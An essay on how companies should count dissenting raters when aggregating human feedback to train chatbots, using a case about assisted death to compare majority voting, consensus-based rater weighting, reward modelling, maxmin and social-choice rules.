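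A moral version would have to use facts that bear on the rater's own reasons. If the palliative physician objects to lethal prescriptions only because he expects vulnerable patients to be pressured, good evidence that they are not should change his answer. If he thinks that a healer must never supply the means of death, the same evidence gives him no reason to change his answer, and keeping it would not be a sign of carelessness.

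The trainee would respond to the wrong facts. If he heard that the legislature had banned lethal prescriptions overnight, he would switch from A to B and say that helping the mother had become wrong. Neither doctor would change their moral view, though both might warn the man about the police. But a philosopher who equates morality with law would switch too, so the developers would still have to ask for reasons.

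## How should dissenting raters be counted when their judgements train an AI system?

Suppose ten raters judge the two answers to the man whose dying mother wants a lethal prescription. Seven, including the oncologist, choose answer A, which explains the legal steps. Three, including the palliative-care physician, choose answer B, which suggests a hospice instead. Assume for now that all ten read carefully. The company has to turn their ten choices into one training signal, and how it should count the three dissenters depends partly on why it asked ten people.

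### What is a rater for?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles that raters can have. In one, called extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time to consider. Raters who disagree with the designers have guessed wrong about what the designers want, so the company can correct or replace them without asking for their reasons, even if they are the majority. OpenAI took this approach openly with InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

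When raters serve as evidence, they tell the designers something they don't already know. If the question is whether a dose is safe, the three dissenters may have made a mistake, or they may have noticed one that the other seven missed. The company should therefore choose raters for their expertise and look into the split. If the question is what the public thinks, nobody has made a mistake and the 7 to 3 split is the result. The company loses part of that result if it records only "A".

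Raters who act as authorities decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the people it will affect. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". The developers may not remove a rater for disagreeing, just as a legislator who loses a vote keeps her seat, and they have no reason to treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality. Coyne thinks raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the developers have agreed to let them decide.

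A company that mixes these roles can defeat its own purpose. If it recruits a representative panel to act as a legislature and then drops the members who disagree with its staff, it ends up with the staff's opinions. Coyne worries most about companies that advertise one role and use another. Such a company could claim that it deferred to the public when it had selected, coached and overruled its raters, and so seem to share the blame for harms that are its own responsibility. But some combinations make sense. For example, a jury's verdict binds people partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how the court chose the jurors.

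Coyne advises choosing the raters' role according to the kind of question they face. If some standard holds regardless of what anyone believes, raters can give evidence about it. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, raters can only extend the designers' views or exercise authority. A moral realist would object that the raters could still be giving evidence of a moral fact. They could be, but nobody can check whether these ten people detect such facts any better than the two doctors do.

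Coyne's examples of how leading developers have treated their raters date from 2022 or earlier. Anthropic's researchers wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", which Coyne reads as treating raters as a source of evidence. DeepMind asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite a survey by Ilias Chalkidis which found that after 2022 the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their raters were and how they trained them, so it is hard to know how the company behind a current chatbot would treat the three.

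### Counting seven against three

The simplest rule is a majority vote. The company records that A is better, and the three leave no trace in the training data.

The best argument for this rule goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose one answer is better, each rater independently picks it 70 percent of the time, and before the vote each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The chance of this 7–3 vote for A is proportional to 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ if A is better, and to 0.3⁷ × 0.7³ if B is better. Dividing the first by the second cancels three votes on each side and gives odds of (7/3)⁴ in favour of A, or about 30 to 1, so A has a 97 percent chance of being better.

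The calculation assumes that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This is false when raters share a theory. Suppose the seven all think that doctors exist to relieve suffering on the patient's terms. If that theory gives the wrong answer here, all seven are wrong, so their votes carry no more evidence than one vote. If the three also share a theory, and each theory is right 70 percent of the time, the evidence is one vote against one and A's chance of being better falls to 50 percent. If the three instead reached B independently, the odds for A are (7/3)¹⁻³, or 9 to 49, which gives it about a 16 percent chance.

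People often get their moral theories from families, churches and professions, so a company can't assume that raters err independently. The 70 percent figure is also an assumption, which the company can't check because it has no answer key for assisted death. If each rater independently picked the better answer 40 percent of the time, then given the same vote, A would have about a one in six chance of being the better answer.

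### Scoring raters by the consensus

Many projects try to improve on a simple vote by giving reliable raters more weight. A common method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. In a simplified form, it works like this:

1. Treat the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often she gave that answer.
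3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Weighting raters by how often they match the consensus works well when the questions have clear answers and careless raters make scattered mistakes. But suppose three of ten raters dissent together on 5 of 20 questions. They match the consensus on the other 15, so the method scores them as 75 percent accurate, and suppose it scores the other seven at 95 percent. A standard weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater is right, which is about 2.9 for each of the seven and 1.1 for each of the three. The three dissenters would have 30 percent of the total weight with equal weights, but now have about 14 percent.

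Three raters might dissent on the same five of 20 questions, all about assisted death, and correctly answer the other 15, which are about spelling and arithmetic and can be checked. Each would score 75 percent, the same as a rater who misclicked on five random questions, so the score can't distinguish dissent from carelessness. If three careless raters each got five random questions wrong, the chance that they would all pick the same five is about 1 in 240 million. The overlap would therefore rule out independent carelessness, but it wouldn't show that the three are right, and they might all have misread the same instruction. The company would see the overlap only if it looked at which questions they dissented on. If it relies on the score, it is judging their competence by whether they agree with the answers they dispute.

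### From 30 percent to almost nothing

The company could instead keep all ten choices and fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. The best fit gives A a lead of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The model then correctly predicts that 70 percent of raters prefer A, so it preserves the size of the split at this stage.

The minority's answer mostly disappears in the next step, when the company trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from the original model. In the standard version, ideal training multiplies the original odds between two answers by e raised to the power of the lead in score divided by the penalty weight. If the original model gave A and B equally often, and the penalty weight is 0.1, a fairly light penalty, then A's lead of 0.847 makes the new odds e^8.47, or about 4,800 to 1. The chatbot now gives B about 0.02 percent of the time, although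 three raters in ten preferred it.

With a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot would give B 30 percent of the time. But a company sets the penalty for other reasons, and a heavy penalty also preserves the original model's flaws. Real training usually stops short of the ideal result, so the chatbot might give B slightly more often than the formula predicts. Still, training rewards the chatbot for giving the best-scoring answer, not for reflecting the range of opinion, so a company can preserve its raters' disagreement in the data and still produce a chatbot that shows almost none of it.

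It isn't obvious that 30 percent would be better, because two sons in identical situations could ask the same question and get opposite advice about their mothers purely by chance. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) discusses a voting rule of this kind, which picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. The rule gives a minority its proportional share and nobody gains by lying, but people may not want a stranger to decide for them. It is fair to the raters but does little to help a son who needs advice.

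### Adding a third answer

Both problems come partly from offering only two answers. Suppose the company adds answer C and asks raters to score each answer from 0 to 10. Answer C explains why some people think helping would be an act of love and others think it would be wrong, and it mentions both the legal steps and the hospice.

| Answer | Value to each of the seven | Value to each of the three | Average | Value to the worse-off group |
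|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 |

A has the highest average, so a company that maximises the average will train its chatbot to give A. If it instead compares answers by how well each serves its worse-off group, it will pick C. Xu and colleagues note that an existing training method, MaxMin-RLHF, optimises for the worst-served group. C also wins if raters approve every answer they value at 5 or more, because all ten approve of C, seven approve of A and three approve of B.

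The average is sensitive to small changes. If one of the seven joined the three, C would have the higher average, 6.4 to 6.0. The three can also get C chosen by exaggerating its value from 7 to 10, which raises its average to 7.2. The seven could respond by reporting C as worthless. Even if everyone is honest, one rater's 7 may not mean the same as another's.

Feffer describes a more general problem with averaging, found by examining a method that other researchers had proposed for programming self-driving cars. Averaging gives a minority less than its proportional share of decisions, and the shortfall is greatest when the minority disagrees most with the majority. Suppose 70 percent of a population shares one list of moral priorities and 30 percent shares another. If the lists are exact opposites, the minority's list cancels out part of the majority's, so the average reflects only the majority's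 priorities and the minority gets almost none of the decisions. If the lists are similar, the minority gets closer to 30 percent of the decisions, but still less than that.

Protecting the worst-off group has the opposite weakness. Suppose an eleventh rater thinks chatbots should never discuss death, and values A, B and C at 0 and a flat refusal at 10. The other ten value the refusal at 1. If the eleventh rater counts as a group, the lowest value any group gives to each of A, B and C is 0, and the lowest for the refusal is 1. The refusal therefore wins under this rule, though ten of the eleven raters think it is nearly worthless. A company that uses the rule has to decide who counts as a group, which it can't do by arithmetic.

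### An experiment on keeping disagreement

These calculations show what each rule does to the three, but not whether the resulting chatbots are better. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this for toxicity, meaning language that is rude, disrespectful or threatening. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. On average, three people rated each of 1,761 replies on a five-point scale. The researchers then combined the ratings in five ways, trained seven small language models on each version, and had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, score the new models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1.

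| What the researchers did with the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Used only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

In a study by Ali and colleagues, keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that suppressing it makes models less safe.

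The comparison with averaging weakens this conclusion. If three people rate a reply 1, 3 and 5, averaging records only a 3 and removes their disagreement from the training data, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done badly because, with about three raters and five possible ratings, there must often have been no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would explain why voting worked little better than using one person's rating.

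The amount of data also matters. Keeping every rating gave the researchers 5,475 ratings to train on, about three times as many as voting did, and they report no comparison using equal numbers of ratings. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the replies, so the unanimous set probably contained fewer than 300 replies. The amount of data can't fully explain the results, though, because averaging produced as many labels as voting and did better.

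The experiment measured toxicity rather than the survival of minority views. Most people want a chatbot to be less toxic, and it could become so without ever giving answer B. The models were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and lacked ordinary safety training, so the result may not carry over to leading systems. The researchers also excluded some dissent by removing about a quarter of the people they had recruited, who had failed attention checks, answered too fast or shown other signs of carelessness. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that developers lose useful information when they reduce careful ratings to a majority vote.

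### Is disagreement valuable in itself?

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should treat disagreement between raters as an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*) because it expresses the plurality of human values, even without evidence that it improves performance. They describe how language technology researchers first treated this disagreement as noise, and later as a signal that could improve models. They want developers to recruit raters as carefully as a good survey does and to publish individual ratings, as Nvidia has since done for HelpSteer2. When a system must reach one decision, they suggest following courts that issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissenting opinions.

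This view has the important advantage of giving a company reason to count the palliative physician's judgement even if majority voting performs best. But it is hard to believe that variation is valuable in itself. If the last defender of slavery changed his mind, there would be less moral variation and nothing to regret. It is more plausible that people with considered views deserve a hearing, which is a reason to keep the physician's judgement but not a distracted rater's careless answer. Xu and colleagues also exclude errors from the variation they want to preserve, though they admit that errors are hard to separate from it reliably.

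Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that dissent is valuable because others can learn from it, since a dissenter may know something they don't. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices a subtle privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows of other datasets someone could combine with it. Her colleagues, who don't know of those datasets, outvote her, and the company mistakes the most useful judgement it received for an outlier. This can happen even when the question has a factual answer, so they reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only on subjective questions.

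They also think that not every minority position deserves to be preserved, and that adding raters from a marginalised group is not enough to include what its members know. In their view, members often gain special insight by thinking together about their situation and resisting mistreatment, not simply by belonging to the group. They recommend asking raters to justify their judgements. If one of the three is a hospice nurse who has seen relatives pressure patients into asking for lethal drugs, her click alone wouldn't show this, but she could explain it in a sentence. Her explanation could persuade some of the seven, or lead the company to add a question about pressure to answer A. The company could also identify bad reasoning and give it less weight.

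### Can a better voting rule settle it?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) discusses a 2024 proposal by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that developers should use this theory to handle diverse human feedback. The theory helps because informal methods of combining ratings can fail in ways that voting theorists already understand.

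For example, adding near-copies of an option should not affect whether a rule chooses that kind of option. Suppose the company shows raters B and four slightly different versions of A, and asks each rater for a single favourite. The seven who prefer A might split 2, 2, 2 and 1 among its versions, and B would win with three votes. Conitzer and colleagues also want rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. The average in the earlier example does give them a reason.

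The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can always meet all three of these conditions: follow any preference that everyone shares, rank two options without regard to what people think of a third, and avoid giving one person all the power. A company can look for a method of combining its raters' judgements that suits its purpose, but it has to decide which conditions it can do without.

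Baum and Slavkovik argue that deciding how to count dissenting raters is itself a moral decision, and that combining people's judgements moves the moral choices without removing them. Someone still has to decide whose judgements count, what to ask and which rule to use. Dying patients have more at stake than anyone else in the answer about assisted death, but a panel of ten raters may include none of them. A company takes a moral position whether it includes some of these patients, gives their ratings extra weight or treats all raters alike.

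The same is true when a company has an AI model rank answers according to written principles, a method called constitutional AI. The company no longer needs raters to compare the answers, but somebody has to write the principles, and the oncologist and the palliative physician would write different ones. Coyne describes a variant in which a representative outside group chooses the principles.

Some questions may not need a collective answer. The economist Amartya Sen argued that certain matters should be up to the individual, whatever the group prefers. Baum and Slavkovik apply this to personal devices. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their phone to block nude images, and a vote among other users should not overrule them. Similarly, the man could ask the chatbot to advise him from within his own religion. But that choice may also affect his mother, who might not share his religion.

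### Who gave the raters the right to decide?

Even if the company finds a good rule, the man may ask why he should accept the result. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued in *AI & Society* in 2025 that crowd judgements on contested moral questions give someone like him neither good evidence that the chatbot's view is right nor a political reason to accept it.

The point about evidence is strong, because Condorcet's argument works only if raters are independent and right more often than not, and a company can't establish either on assisted death. But the reasons raters give can be useful evidence even if their votes aren't. If the hospice nurse reports that relatives often pressure patients, others can check whether she is right.

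The political point depends on how the company chose the raters. People who happened to apply for the work have no authority over the man. Coyne thinks a representative group chosen by lot might have some, and notes that some philosophers would choose legislators the same way. But ten people are too few. If the public were evenly divided, about a third of random panels of ten would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3. A much larger panel would solve this problem, but it would not make the company's questions neutral, and the man never agreed to let the panel decide.

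Majority rule is also easier to accept for people who expect to win some of the time. The palliative physician may lose the vote on assisted death and win a later one on another issue. A religious minority that loses every vote it cares about has less reason to accept the outcome. Schuster and Kilov's objection therefore seems right about how companies usually hire raters, but weaker against a large random panel with real power. Even such a panel would have a better claim to decide what the chatbot may say than to tell the man what is right.

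### The rater who prefers cruelty

The strongest worry about protecting dissenters is that some of them are cruel or badly mistaken. Suppose a twelfth rater prefers an answer that mocks the dying woman. He reads carefully, passes every attention check and gives the same rating a month later. He may have a theory, perhaps that the weak deserve contempt. If the company preserves every competent person's dissent, it has to preserve his. Presenting both sides doesn't solve this problem, since a chatbot that answered a question about slavery with the case for and against it would be giving a terrible answer.

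Nothing in the rater's conduct suggests carelessness, though the company might want to call him incompetent and delete his ratings as noise. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would at least say that he has a conceptual deficiency, because he sees nothing wrong with humiliating someone for pleasure. But a company that removes people for their verdicts could remove the palliative physician in the same way, much as the Quakers disowned Benjamin Lay because they thought he was a troublemaker.

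The company should refuse to train on the cruel rating and say that it is doing so because the answer is cruel. It would then be relying on its own moral judgement, as it does when it uses raters to extend its designers' views, and outsiders could criticise that judgement. If it deleted the rating as poor-quality data, nobody would know that it had taken a moral position. The company might still draw the line in the wrong place, but openness makes it easier to notice if it has excluded someone like Lay.

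### Which dissent to filter, weigh and keep visible

The company should discard a rating only when there is evidence of carelessness or misunderstanding apart from the verdict itself, such as a failed attention check or a rater's admission that she clicked the wrong button. Disagreement with the majority is a good reason to look more closely at a rating, but it isn't evidence of this kind. The same test should apply to raters who agree with the majority, because a distracted rater can also click the majority's answer by accident.

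The company should weigh dissent about facts by the evidence. Coyne recommends splitting a rater's task into separate questions, which helps here because a choice between responses A and B combines several. Whether A describes the law correctly is a factual question, so one lawyer among the raters should count for more than nine people who are guessing. The chatbot's tone is largely up to the company. A representative panel's claim to decide is strongest on whether the chatbot should take a side on assisted death.

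A company training a chatbot should keep dissent visible when careful people who know the facts still disagree about what is right. It should store individual ratings with the reasons for them, and train the chatbot to tell users about the disagreement when they ask. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest a limit. A balanced presentation makes sense if the competing views are equally well justified, but it would exaggerate the case for the outlier if there is a justified consensus. The company will have to judge which case applies, and it should not rely on the raters' vote alone.

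Suppose the company no longer assumes that all ten raters read carefully, and asks the three who chose B why they did. One had the television on and can't remember the question, so the company removes his rating. Another thought assisted death was illegal where the man lives, and she changes her answer to A when she learns that it isn't. The third, the palliative physician, knows the law and gives the same reasons he has given for ten years. The vote is now 8 to 1, but his view is no weaker than when two other people seemed to share it. Surveys also show that both the public and bioethicists are far more divided than 8 to 1. The company should still train the chatbot to give answer C.
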